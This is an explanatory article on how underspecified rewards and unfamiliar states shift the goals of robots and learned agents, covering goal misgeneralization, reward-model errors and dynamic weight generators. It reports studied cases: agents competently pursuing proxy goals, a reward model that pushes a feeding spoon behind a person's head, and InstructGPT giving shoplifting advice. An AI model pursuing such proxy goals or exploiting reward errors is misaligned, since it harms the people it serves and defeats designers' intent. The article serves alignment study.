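# How Unfamiliar States and Underspecified Objectives Shift the Goals of Autonomous Systems

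## Objectives, weights and unfamiliar states

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions as it runs, such as a robot, a dispatch algorithm, or a language model that operates other software. Such systems usually serve several competing aims. To the extent that designers set the balance between these aims, they do so through the score the system learns to maximise and the situations it practises on. The balance can look exactly right in similar situations but shift in unfamiliar ones, even when no part of the system has failed, especially if neither the score nor the practice established how the aims should trade off.

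A robot that delivers parcels along city pavements should be fast, conserve its battery and keep its distance from people. Its *state* at any moment consists of its position, speed and remaining charge, and the positions of the people around it. It takes an *action*, such as a forward speed and a rate of turn, according to its *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions. The policy is now usually a neural network. In *reinforcement learning*, software computes a *reward* after each action in training, a number that is higher the better the step went, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, so the algorithm maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is just below 1.

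*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot similar to this one, but without the battery term. Its policy steers a small wheeled research robot among pedestrians. The policy receives an observation rather than the full state, consisting of the direction of the goal, the robot's own motion, and three successive laser scans at ankle height. It then computes a probability for every combination of forward and turning speed. It learned in a simulator with seven kinds of scene, including a corridor with oncoming walkers, a bottleneck and groups of people standing still.

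The *training distribution* is the set of situations that training produces, with the frequency of each. An *out-of-distribution state*, or unfamiliar state, is absent from training or very rare in it. Vaglio and colleagues made six more scenes for testing only, including an S-shaped corridor and a row of rooms with narrow doorways. A less obvious difference was that the simulated pedestrians reacted to the robot during the evaluation. In training, they had walked as if it were not there, which forced the policy to learn to dodge.

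A state can be unfamiliar even when each of its features is familiar. Suppose that in training the delivery robot met dense crowds only around noon, when fully charged, and ran low on battery only late in the evening, when the streets were empty. A low battery in a dense crowd is then out of distribution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a distributional shift as a change that gives some variables of the environment new conditional distributions. In this example, the variable is the robot's charge, conditional on the crowd.

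### What a weight means

The usual way to fold several aims into one reward is a weighted sum:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

For the delivery robot, let f₁ measure speed, f₂ charge saved and f₃ distance from people, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive and by convention add up to 1, but only their ratios matter, since doubling all of them doubles every reward and doesn't change the best policy. Each ratio is an exchange rate between two features. If f₂ stays the same, the reward stays level when w₁Δf₁ + w₃Δf₃ = 0, so the robot needs w₃/w₁ units of extra speed to make up for one unit of lost distance. In some applications the weights are prices. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of commodities whose market prices fluctuate.

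When a crowd blocks the pavement, the robot can cut through or go round. Cutting through scores 0.9 on speed, 0.8 on charge and 0.2 on distance, while going round scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, cutting through totals 0.53 and going round totals 0.68, so the robot goes round. If the weights on charge and distance are swapped, the totals become 0.71 and 0.53, and the robot drives into the crowd, although its vision, steering and map haven't changed. The relative importance a system gives each of its aims is its *objective weighting*. Many systems have no written weights, but their choices imply a weighting.

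Written weights are easy to misread. *OptArgus* (2026), a catalogue of errors in optimisation models, includes a case where a designer measures cost in money and emissions in tons and sets both weights to 1, so one term swamps the other. Vaglio and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.15 for intruding on a pedestrian's personal space and 0.02 for speed, a ratio of 7.5. But the intrusion penalty grows gradually inside a radius of half a metre, so a robot that passes 40 centimetres from the centre of someone's body at full speed loses 0.06 per step and gains 0.02, a ratio of 3. The same reward has a penalty of 9 for a run that times out and 3.5 for one that ends in a contact for which the robot was not mainly to blame, a comparison few people would think to state aloud.

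The weights usually don't reflect a considered judgement of priorities either. Vaglio and colleagues chose theirs in preliminary training runs to keep the terms at comparable magnitudes. *EmoBipedNav* (2025), which presents a navigation system for two-legged robots, also tunes its reward by trial because the terms interact strongly, and it calls the resulting combination suboptimal. A weight chosen this way both converts units and expresses a view about importance, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

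### Three failures that look alike

A bystander sees the delivery robot push through a crowd. The many moving legs may have confused its perception and left it unable to act sensibly, which would be a *capability failure*. Or the designers may have set the weight on distance too low, so that the robot did what its reward favoured. A third possibility is that the reward was right and training went well, but on a low battery in a crowd the policy keeps less distance from people to save charge, which it never did before. This is an *objective shift*, which is a change in the weighting that a system's behaviour shows when it moves from familiar to unfamiliar states. Such a change is a failure only if the designers would reject it, and a robot about to run flat perhaps should give charge more weight.

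*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed a capability failure in one test and a wrong goal in another. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training it had a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent had learned to follow its partner.

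*Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar states, after training that looked successful. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be able to do what its designers intended in the new setting, or be quickly tunable to do it. Otherwise they count the case as a failure of capability. The distinction affects how much harm to expect. The stuck agent scored about zero, while the one that followed its bad partner did far worse than an agent moving at random.

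The first check on a failure is to compute the reward for what the system did. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a system with a wrong reward, which scores well on that reward while doing something nobody wanted, from a system with a misgeneralized goal, which scores badly. A system that lacks the capability to do the task also scores badly, so a low score doesn't show whether the system was competently pursuing a different goal. To test for this, Langosco and colleagues calculate whether the recorded path is more probable if some goal produced it or if a fixed rule without a goal did. In a small grid maze, a path that led to the place where the goal had been in training had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. The method quickly becomes intractable in large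 environments. For their video-game agents, they instead argue from a plausible hypothesis about the *behavioural objective*, the goal that best explains what a system does, whatever it was trained on.

Checking the score fails when the reward is itself a learned model. *GIFT* (2026), a study of robots that infer a reward from human demonstrations, gives the example of a reward learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush. That reward may assign arbitrary values when the object is modelling clay, even if the two objects play the same role in the task. A high score then proves little, because the reward is itself unreliable in the unfamiliar state.

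It is sometimes unclear whether a system misgeneralized its goal or was rewarded for the wrong behaviour. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to shoplift. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, but suspect that the model saw few harmful questions in training, so that the goal of being informative fitted the ratings as well as the intended balance did. However, the raters were told to put helpfulness first. If they did so when rating answers to harmful questions, the reward favoured the bad answer and no goal misgeneralized. One of the model's creators guessed that the ratings for such questions were simply noisy.

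### Two senses of "shift"

In some systems, the objective weights change from moment to moment. A *weight generator*, a learned component, reads the current state and outputs the weights to act on. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "weight adjuster" that resets the balance of objectives as the robot walks, while the underlying policy stays frozen. A penalty on abrupt changes keeps the weights steady, but it weakens when the robot's commands or posture change quickly.

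In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback*, Wu, Hou and Xie (2026) describe another such system, which the food-delivery company DoorDash uses. About every 20 seconds, the system adjusts the weight on fast delivery separately for each store, multiplying it by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 based on the backlog of orders, how long couriers wait and how scarce they are. The researchers write that the policy's reliability depends heavily on the market staying stable after deployment.

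Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, express the mechanism as w = e(s), where the weights w are a function e of the state s. Training shapes e only on the states it visits. They warn that in autonomous decision systems, unfamiliar states may trigger unexpected changes in the weights, particularly when the objective used to train e is underspecified.

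Most systems have no weight generator, but a new state can still reveal a fixed disposition for the first time. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where collecting an apple earned it a point and colliding with a monster lost it one. Shields earned nothing but destroyed any monster that ran into their bearer. The best policy is to gather shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often got rid of the monsters, creating an unfamiliar state, and then kept gathering shields instead of focusing on apples. An observer who fitted weights to the agent's first 25 steps could have inferred the intended goal, but at step 150 the same policy fits a different goal. Langosco and colleagues report a similar result in the video game CoinRun, where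 an agent that seemed to be pursuing a coin was heading for the right-hand end of the level.

In practice, engineers can inspect a weight generator more directly than a fixed disposition. The generator outputs numbers, which software can log and compare with limits, whereas a fixed disposition shows only in behaviour, and someone has to arrange the state that brings it out. But a weight generator is also a fixed function once its training ends. Its output for a low battery in a crowd is already determined, even if nobody has tested that case, so a test before deployment can reveal how either system will respond. The only exception is a system that keeps learning in use, because its future policy does not exist yet.

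### Two sources of underspecification

An *underspecified objective* is one that, together with its training data, fits several different goals. This can happen in two ways, which need different fixes.

One problem is a gap in the objective. If the delivery robot's reward has terms for speed and distance but none for the battery, a policy that conserves charge and a policy that wastes it can earn the same reward. The reward does not specify how bad it is for the robot to be stranded. The standard illustration is Lavaland, a toy world whose designers scored the kinds of terrain they had thought of but forgot lava. More training will not help here because the reward does not specify the right trade-off, so someone has to decide what it should be.

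The other is a gap in the data. If the robot's reward has all three terms with exactly the right weights, but low charge and crowds never coincide in training, then "keep your distance" and "keep your distance unless the battery is low" earn identical rewards in every situation the robot meets. The second is a *proxy goal*, one that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Here the reward does specify which goal is correct, and the repair is to train in a *distinguishing situation*, where the two goals require different actions. The gap can be partial. The monster world's short episodes contained enough information to tell the goals apart, since the agent ate some apples and never earned a point for a shield, but a policy with the wrong goal lost too little reward for training to correct it. When Shah and colleagues lengthened the training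 episodes to 100 steps, the agent behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

Researchers classify these gaps differently. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective designers have in mind, the design objective they actually write, and the revealed objective that best describes the resulting behaviour. A mismatch between ideal and design is an "outer" alignment problem, and one between design and behaviour is an "inner" alignment problem. They use "underspecification" for the gap in the data when the feedback is correct, so it counts as an inner problem, whereas a forgotten battery term would be an outer one. Liu and colleagues instead apply the term to the designers' objective itself. Their example is a system trained only to survive, whose reward does not guarantee a proper balance of safety, efficiency and human welfare.

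Here the term covers both gaps, because an assessor watching a robot in a crowd cannot tell which one is causing its behavior. *Outer objective* means only the reward, score or written instruction that designers use to train or direct a system. An outer objective can therefore be correct in every term and still be underspecified if the training data had no cases that tested its trade-offs.

### The order of work

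An engineer building such a system, or an assessor judging whether it is ready, works roughly as follows.

1. List the aims and find the trade-offs that the outer objective and the training data leave undecided.
2. If the system has a weight generator, check what weights it outputs, and in which states.
3. Work out which of the goals that fit the training is the likeliest to result. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a problem of prediction, with more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 unfamiliar environments for each. For a language-model agent, find out what it does when its instructions conflict.
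4. Rewrite the objective so that it allows for what its authors may have left out.
5. Add distinguishing situations to the training.
6. Test for a shift before deployment, in states that training did not contain.
7. Monitor the system in operation, and have a *fallback controller* ready, a simpler and separately checked controller that takes over when the main system is not trusted.

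## Finding what the stated objective leaves undecided

When an objective is a weighted sum of features, an engineer can calculate which trade-offs the training leaves open. The engineer needs a list of the features that matter and a record of the training situations, with the options the system had in each. The engineer then works out which changes to the weights would leave every comparison between those options the same.

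### The undecided-direction check

An option a has feature scores φ(a), and two options in the same situation differ by d = φ(a) − φ(b). A system with weights w prefers a to b by the margin w·d, the sum of each weight times the difference in its feature. Adding a vector v to the weights changes the margin to w·d + v·d. This leaves every training margin unchanged if v is orthogonal to every difference d that training produced, meaning v·d = 0 for each of them.

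The differences form a matrix D, with one row per difference and one column for each of the k features. The vectors v that pass the test make up the null space of D, which has k − rank(D) dimensions. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. Each dimension is an *undecided direction*, a way of moving weight between aims that makes no difference in training. For a system that acts over many steps, each row compares two whole courses of action, with each feature summed over time and discounted as the reward is.

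Consider a self-driving delivery van with three features: progress, lane-keeping and distance from people. In training, people stand only at the roadside, so whenever the van leaves its lane it also gets closer to someone, and the last two scores always change together. Three of the training comparisons might look like this:

| Comparison | Progress | Lane-keeping | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
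| Wait behind a parked lorry, rather than pass it on the verge | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Drive fast on a clear road, rather than slowly | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a bend, rather than cut it | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns are identical, so the rank is 2 and one direction is undecided, (0, 1, −1), which moves weight from distance to lane-keeping. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) differ only along this direction. Both give margins of 0.40, 0.08 and 0.36, so more training on the same kind of road would not distinguish them.

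Then a person steps into the lane. Carrying on scores 0.6 for progress, 1.0 for lane-keeping and 0.1 for distance, while going round scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Training has fixed the sum of the lane-keeping and distance weights at 0.8, but not the split between them. If lane-keeping has a weight of 0.6, carrying on wins by 0.74 to 0.40. If distance has a weight of 0.6, going round wins by 0.68 to 0.38. The van goes round only if the weight on distance is above 0.4125.

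The remedy depends on where the weights come from. If a designer wrote them, they already specify the right answer, and only the training data has a gap. If software inferred them from people's choices, the right answer is still undecided, and the engineer has to go back and ask those people.

Some undecided directions are harmless. To check whether v is, the engineer takes its dot product with the difference between the options in each situation that could plausibly arise after deployment. Where the product is zero, v has no effect on the choice. For the person in the lane, the difference is (0.1, 0.8, −0.8) and the product is 1.6, so v can affect the choice. It also helps to look for features that never varied in training, since each one produces a column of zeros and its own undecided direction.

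Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that small errors in a matrix can change its rank and make a test based on rank misleading. Suppose the van once left its lane with slightly less effect on distance than on lane-keeping, so that one row is (−0.4, 0.61, 0.60). The rank rises to 3 and the undecided direction disappears, although the two sets of weights differ by only 0.004 on that comparison. It is safer to compute the singular values of D, which measure how much the data vary in each direction, and to treat a very small one as zero. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a related measure, the sensitivity of an expert's behaviour to a change of reward in a given direction. The lower the sensitivity, the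 more demonstrations it takes to estimate the reward in that direction. If the sensitivity is zero, no number of demonstrations is enough.

### What the check misses

The matrix has columns only for the listed features. If the engineer forgets distance from people, the van's matrix has two columns and a rank of 2, so the check finds nothing undecided even though the omission makes the gap worse. Adding a column cannot reduce the number of undecided directions, so a longer list is safer, although training then needs more variety to settle all the weights. No list can be exhaustive, which is why methods such as inverse reward design treat the written reward only as evidence of what its author wanted.

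In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm watches someone move a coffee mug across a table along a curved path. The demonstration could mean that the robot should stay close to the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or simply move in curves, a feature that few people would list. With only five features, each of which a user may want more of, want less of or not care about, there are 242 possible preferences. *Masked IRL* adds a spoken instruction, which a language model uses to identify the relevant parts of the robot's state. This outperformed earlier language-based methods by up to 15%, with up to 4.7 times less data. An instruction such as "stay away" is also ambiguous, so the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to guess what the user meant to avoid.

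The check also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. A neural network's reward can also depend on their squares, products and thresholds. The rule "keep your distance unless the battery is low" depends on the product of charge and distance, so it appears in the matrix only if that product has its own column. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found a case where the missing column was an absolute value. They trained a reward model for a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In most training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position rise and fall together. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot tried to move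 the spoon behind the person's head.

Data that record only which option someone chose leave a further ambiguity. The rank calculation treats each margin as known, but a choice shows only that the margin was positive. If someone would have the van wait behind the lorry, then −0.4w₁ + 0.6(w₂ + w₃) > 0. Since the weights add up to 1, w₁ must be below 0.6. The other two choices in the table add only that w₁ is above zero, so the weight on progress could be anywhere between 0 and 0.6, even though the rank calculation counts it as settled. The calculation therefore gives only a minimum for the number of undecided directions.

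*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that human comparisons with random mistakes can carry more information than perfect ones. If people make mistakes more often when two options are close in value, the frequency of mistakes reveals how far apart the two values are. This requires many judgements of each pair and an accurate model of how people err, both of which are hard to get.

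The kind of feedback also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds in a small grid world. With only five queries, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because each one implies that the expert rejected every alternative. With unlimited queries, comparisons between arbitrary pairs of trajectories did better. Emergency stops came last in both cases, because a stop carries information only about features on the robot's path. But the experiments had no randomness. Skalse and colleagues point out that when outcomes are uncertain, a perfect ranking of them is not enough. A person may rank "on time" above "late" and "late" above "stranded", but the ranking doesn't determine whether to accept a 5% risk of being stranded in order to arrive on time.

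### How much of a reward the data can identify

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. When Ng and Russell introduced the problem, they noted that behaviour cannot identify the exact reward, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now call a reward *partially identifiable* if several candidates fit even unlimited data.

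*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that data from one expert in one environment determine the reward only up to a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state. Adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, because the amount added on entering a state is cancelled on leaving it. Since Φ can take any value at each state, the data leave as many directions of the reward undecided as there are states.

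A second environment can remove most of this freedom. Rolland and colleagues consider two experts who share a reward but act in environments with different dynamics, so the same actions have different effects. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant if and only if a matrix of the transition probabilities has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. They also prove that if the environment includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather, some rewards stay unidentifiable with any number of experts. For example, an expert's behaviour would never reveal a reward for sunshine, because no action affects the weather.

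For the same reason, a bonus for sunshine does no harm. Skalse and colleagues generalize this distinction by comparing the ambiguity in a data source with the ambiguity that a given use can tolerate. Most sources are good enough for computing the best policy in the environment where the data came from, and the main exception is noise-free comparisons.

A change of environment removes that assurance. Suppose the van's brakes stop it nine times in ten on dry roads, and it skids otherwise. If stopping earns a reward of 1 and skidding earns −9, braking averages zero, just as it would if both earned zero. Demonstrations on dry roads therefore fit either reward. On ice, where half of all attempts end in a skid, the first reward averages −4 and the second still averages zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics differ, a reward learned from this kind of data can take any average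 value. Their proof requires that the reward depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself, and that the data show only how good each action is on average. Direct comparisons between a stop and a skid would distinguish the two rewards.

Larian and colleagues apply the algebra of the undecided-direction check to whole environments. If the trajectories possible in one environment span fewer directions than those of two environments together, some wrong reward fits all the feedback the first could supply but not the feedback from the second. To test whether covering more directions helps in practice, they generated 50 grid worlds with a common reward and held ten back. They chose environments and queries to cover every constraint obtainable in the other 40. They then measured *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for the same situation. The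 resulting reward led to zero regret in the ten unseen worlds. The same number of queries drawn at random covered only a small fraction of the constraints and left substantial regret.

Villin and colleagues give a formula for the loss in a new environment. Roughly, it is at most

C/N + B·g,

where N is the number of demonstrations, C and B are constants, and g measures how strongly good behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no training environment covers. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. In their experiments, 100 demonstrations from a single environment gave a worst-case loss of 0.18 across 1,000 unseen environments. When they spread the same number evenly over ten diverse environments, the loss was 0.03. These were small environments with 20 states and weighted-sum rewards, but the practical advice is plain enough: before paying for more data, check whether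 the data could settle the question.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure how much depends on an undecided trade-off. They take the *feasible set*, which contains every reward that fits the feedback, and choose the answer whose worst-case error across the set is smallest. In their example, a simulated person called Alice likes some objects on a three-lane road more than others, and the task is to estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true figure is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible rewards put it anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so it's still unclear which policy she prefers. The midpoint, 0.2, is off by at most 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, as most existing methods do, risks an error of about 1.64.

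The same calculation works for the van. With the weight on progress at 0.2, the margin for continuing towards the person ranges from −0.62 to 0.66, depending on how the remaining 0.8 is split between lane-keeping and distance. That interval gives an assessor good reason to send the objective back. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers only questions about how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. The width of the interval is also only as reliable as the list of features used to calculate it.

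### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

Designers who can't write down the weights often fit a reward model to people's comparisons, then measure its accuracy on held-out comparisons. High accuracy is weak evidence about the trade-offs, because two sets of weights that differ only in ways the comparisons leave undecided are equally accurate.

Tien and colleagues measured how large the gap can be between a reward model's accuracy and the behaviour of a policy trained on it. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they used a known reward to generate 52,326 comparisons and fitted a reward model to them. They then trained one policy on the model and another on the true reward.

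| Task | Accuracy on held-back comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so the fault lay in the reward, not the policy training. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun in place. Its reward model had received joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward but correlated with it in the data. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed these inputs. Throughout, the reward models' accuracy poorly predicted how the policies would behave. Some models with accuracy above 99% still produced bad policies, and higher accuracy sometimes went with worse behaviour.

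*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this kind of failure with a reward r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what people want and s is a spurious feature that the preference data also reward. As long as q and s occur together, r predicts people's judgements well whatever the value of α. When they stop occurring together, a system that maximises r may increase s even when that reduces q. For the van, α is the share of the 0.8 that goes to distance from people.

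Optimisation makes errors in the reward model more harmful because it pushes the policy towards behaviour that the model scores too highly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error using two quantities, the reward model's error on its training data and a factor for how far the policy strays from that data. If a reward model is badly wrong in one training situation in a thousand, its average error looks negligible, but a policy that spends half its time in that situation meets the error 500 times as often. The bound assumes that everything the policy does has some chance of appearing in the training data, so it doesn't apply to situations that the training data excluded altogether.

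A small error in the estimated values guarantees low regret if the data cover the situations that the best policy would visit. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that regret is then at most a constant times the error. But the constant can be large, because it grows with 1/(1 − γ) and with the square root of κ, a limit on how much more often a situation comes up under the best policy than in the data. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 100, these factors alone multiply the error by 1,000.

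Good coverage doesn't help if the model is wrong about what people are judging. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example with three states, in which a state with a reward of −1 per step leads to another with a reward of M. The reward function that best fits the comparisons equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant, so the state with the negative reward seems rewarding in itself. A policy that maximises this inferred reward stays there and receives −1 per step for ever, whereas the best policy has a positive average reward.

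### Underspecification in machine learning generally

Objectives other than rewards can have the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They compare such a process to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The van's weights are underdetermined in the same way.

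D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with two days, so both fit early case counts equally well. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. They found that the forecast depended on the fitting software's initial guess, and that models with an identical fit could predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

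Genetic risk scores are a real-data example with the same structure as the van's two matching columns. These scores add up the effects of many variants, and neighbouring variants are so closely correlated that analysts usually keep just one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that differed in which variant they kept. All performed about equally well on British patients, who resembled the training population. On other patients their performance varied far more, and a score's rank in the British group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other group (0.135).

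For neural networks, where nobody can list the features, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only details such as the random seed. Fifty copies of an image classifier all reached an accuracy close to 75.9%. But on stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary test data don't cover, near-identical models diverged in every application they studied, from medical imaging to language processing. An engineer can do the same with a policy or a reward model by training several copies and looking for states in which they disagree. Disagreement is good evidence that the objective leaves something undecided, but agreement is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a few seeds produce only some of the models that would fit.

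Builders of reward models have since applied the idea by combining several models into one. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), such ensembles hold up better in unfamiliar conditions but keep some blind spots that a policy can exploit. One reason is that the combined models can share a mistake. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so every accurate copy of the classifier would learn to use them, and an engineer comparing the copies would see no disagreement.

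## Checking systems that set their own weights

The undecided-direction check assumes fixed weights, but a weight generator computes new ones for each state. An engineer can inspect those weights before the system goes into service. However, they affect behaviour only through the controller, which may handle the same weights well in one state and badly in another, so the check has to cover both the generator and the controller.

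### How dynamic weights work

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each aim instead of adding them up at the start. Researchers first studied changes in the weights on these rewards as imposed from outside, such as when a rise in fuel prices makes a faster journey no longer worth the extra fuel. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) credits this setting to Natarajan and Tadepalli, whose 2005 algorithm stored a policy for each set of weights it encountered. When the weights changed, the algorithm resumed learning from the stored policy that scored best under the new ones. This method is practical only when a table can list every state. Abels and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network that takes the weights as an extra input and estimates the future total for each aim separately, so one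 network can handle many trade-offs.

The test problem is a cart that mines two ores and sells them at a base while prices fluctuate. In the default version, the possible weights fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. A network that trains only on recent experience tends to forget the policies for weights it hasn't trained on lately. To prevent this, each update uses both the current weights and a randomly chosen earlier set, and a second memory keeps whole episodes with widely differing outcomes. Checking such a controller therefore means checking whether both the states and the weights it encounters are familiar from training.

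The term "dynamic weights" can also refer to weights that change only during training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust a language model's reward weights for accuracy, brevity and clarity, partly because some aims stop improving sooner than others. The finished model has no weight generator to inspect, so an assessor has to treat it like any other system with a fixed policy.

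Lu and colleagues also point out that weighted sums can't reach every reasonable compromise. Suppose a delivery robot approaching a crowd can carry on, stop or slow down. Carrying on scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, stopping scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety, and slowing down scores 0.45 for both. If the weights sum to 1, slowing down always totals 0.45, while either carrying on or stopping totals at least 0.5, so no weights a generator could output would make the robot slow down. It is worth listing the actions that the controller won't take under any weights before testing the generator.

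### A generator trained only on survival

In a two-level system, one network chooses the reward weights and another acts on them. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi et al., 2025) describes such a system for animated characters and robots that imitate recorded human motion, with seven rewards covering features such as joint angles and smoothness. In simulation, a high-level policy chose the weights as the motion unfolded, but the researchers tuned them by hand for the physical robot. They note that smoothness usually needs a much higher weight on real hardware than in simulation. A network that learned to choose weights in simulation may therefore choose the wrong ones for a physical robot.

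Liu and colleagues use the same two levels to study how priorities could arise from a single overall goal. They first train a controller on many different weightings and then freeze it. For each state s, action a and set of weights w, it estimates a vector Q(s, a, w), which contains the discounted future reward for each aim. The weight generator then supplies the weights, w = e(s), and the controller picks the action with the highest weighted total:

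a = the action that maximises w · Q(s, a, w)

The generator's training reward is 1 for each step the agent survives and 0 when the episode ends. A second network, the critic, learns to predict long-run survival from the state and the weights, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator to raise that prediction. No rule links low energy to a high weight on energy. The generator can only select among actions that the frozen controller would take under some weighting.

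The harder of their two test games takes place on a four-by-four grid with two fruit trees, a box of batteries and a danger zone. The aims are achievement, which comes from collecting fruit, energy and safety. Every action uses a unit of energy, and a battery restores the full charge. Entering the centre of the danger zone ends the episode, and entering any other cell of the zone ends it half the time. The agent can also ask for help, which ends the episode too. The results were as follows, with standard deviations for survival:

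| How the system sets its weights | Survival steps | Steps in danger zone | Fruit collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned generator | 14.81 ± 9.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rule based on remaining batteries | 14.39 ± 9.44 | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Hand-written rule based on energy level | 13.62 ± 8.86 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| Best fixed weights (all on energy) | 14.24 ± 9.15 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| No weights, trained directly on survival | 16.26 ± 9.04 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

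The generator leads the better hand-written rule by 0.42 steps, less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. If episode lengths were normally distributed, a random episode under the generator would outlast one under the rule about 51% of the time. With standard deviations this large, a gap of 0.42 would need about 3,900 episodes per system to pass the usual 5% significance test. The lead over the best fixed weights would need about 2,100, and the deficit of 1.45 against direct training about 320. Liu and colleagues ran 20,000 episodes to map the rewards under fixed weights but don't say how many they ran for this comparison. They attribute the large standard deviations to the random terminations in the danger zone.

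More episodes would not settle whether the method is better, because a second training run could produce a different generator. Liu and colleagues plot learning curves for five runs, but in the comparison they report only a single mean for the generator, without the spread between runs. The baselines are also modest, since both hand-written rules keep the safety weight at 0.05 throughout and the fixed weights in the table are spaced 0.2 apart. On this evidence, the generator seems to perform about as well as a sensible rule and probably worse than a policy trained directly on survival.

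A simpler game, on a three-by-three grid without the danger zone, gives a firmer result. Over 200,000 episodes, the generator averaged 14.97 steps, compared with 14.53 for the better hand-written rule, 12.88 for the best fixed weights and 16.00 for direct training. Chance variation between episodes can't explain these gaps, because there were so many episodes and the standard deviations were close to 4. Variation between training runs still might.

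Liu and colleagues explain the shortfall against direct training by the controller's limited repertoire. They prove that the loss is at most

γ/(1 − γ) · ε · V,

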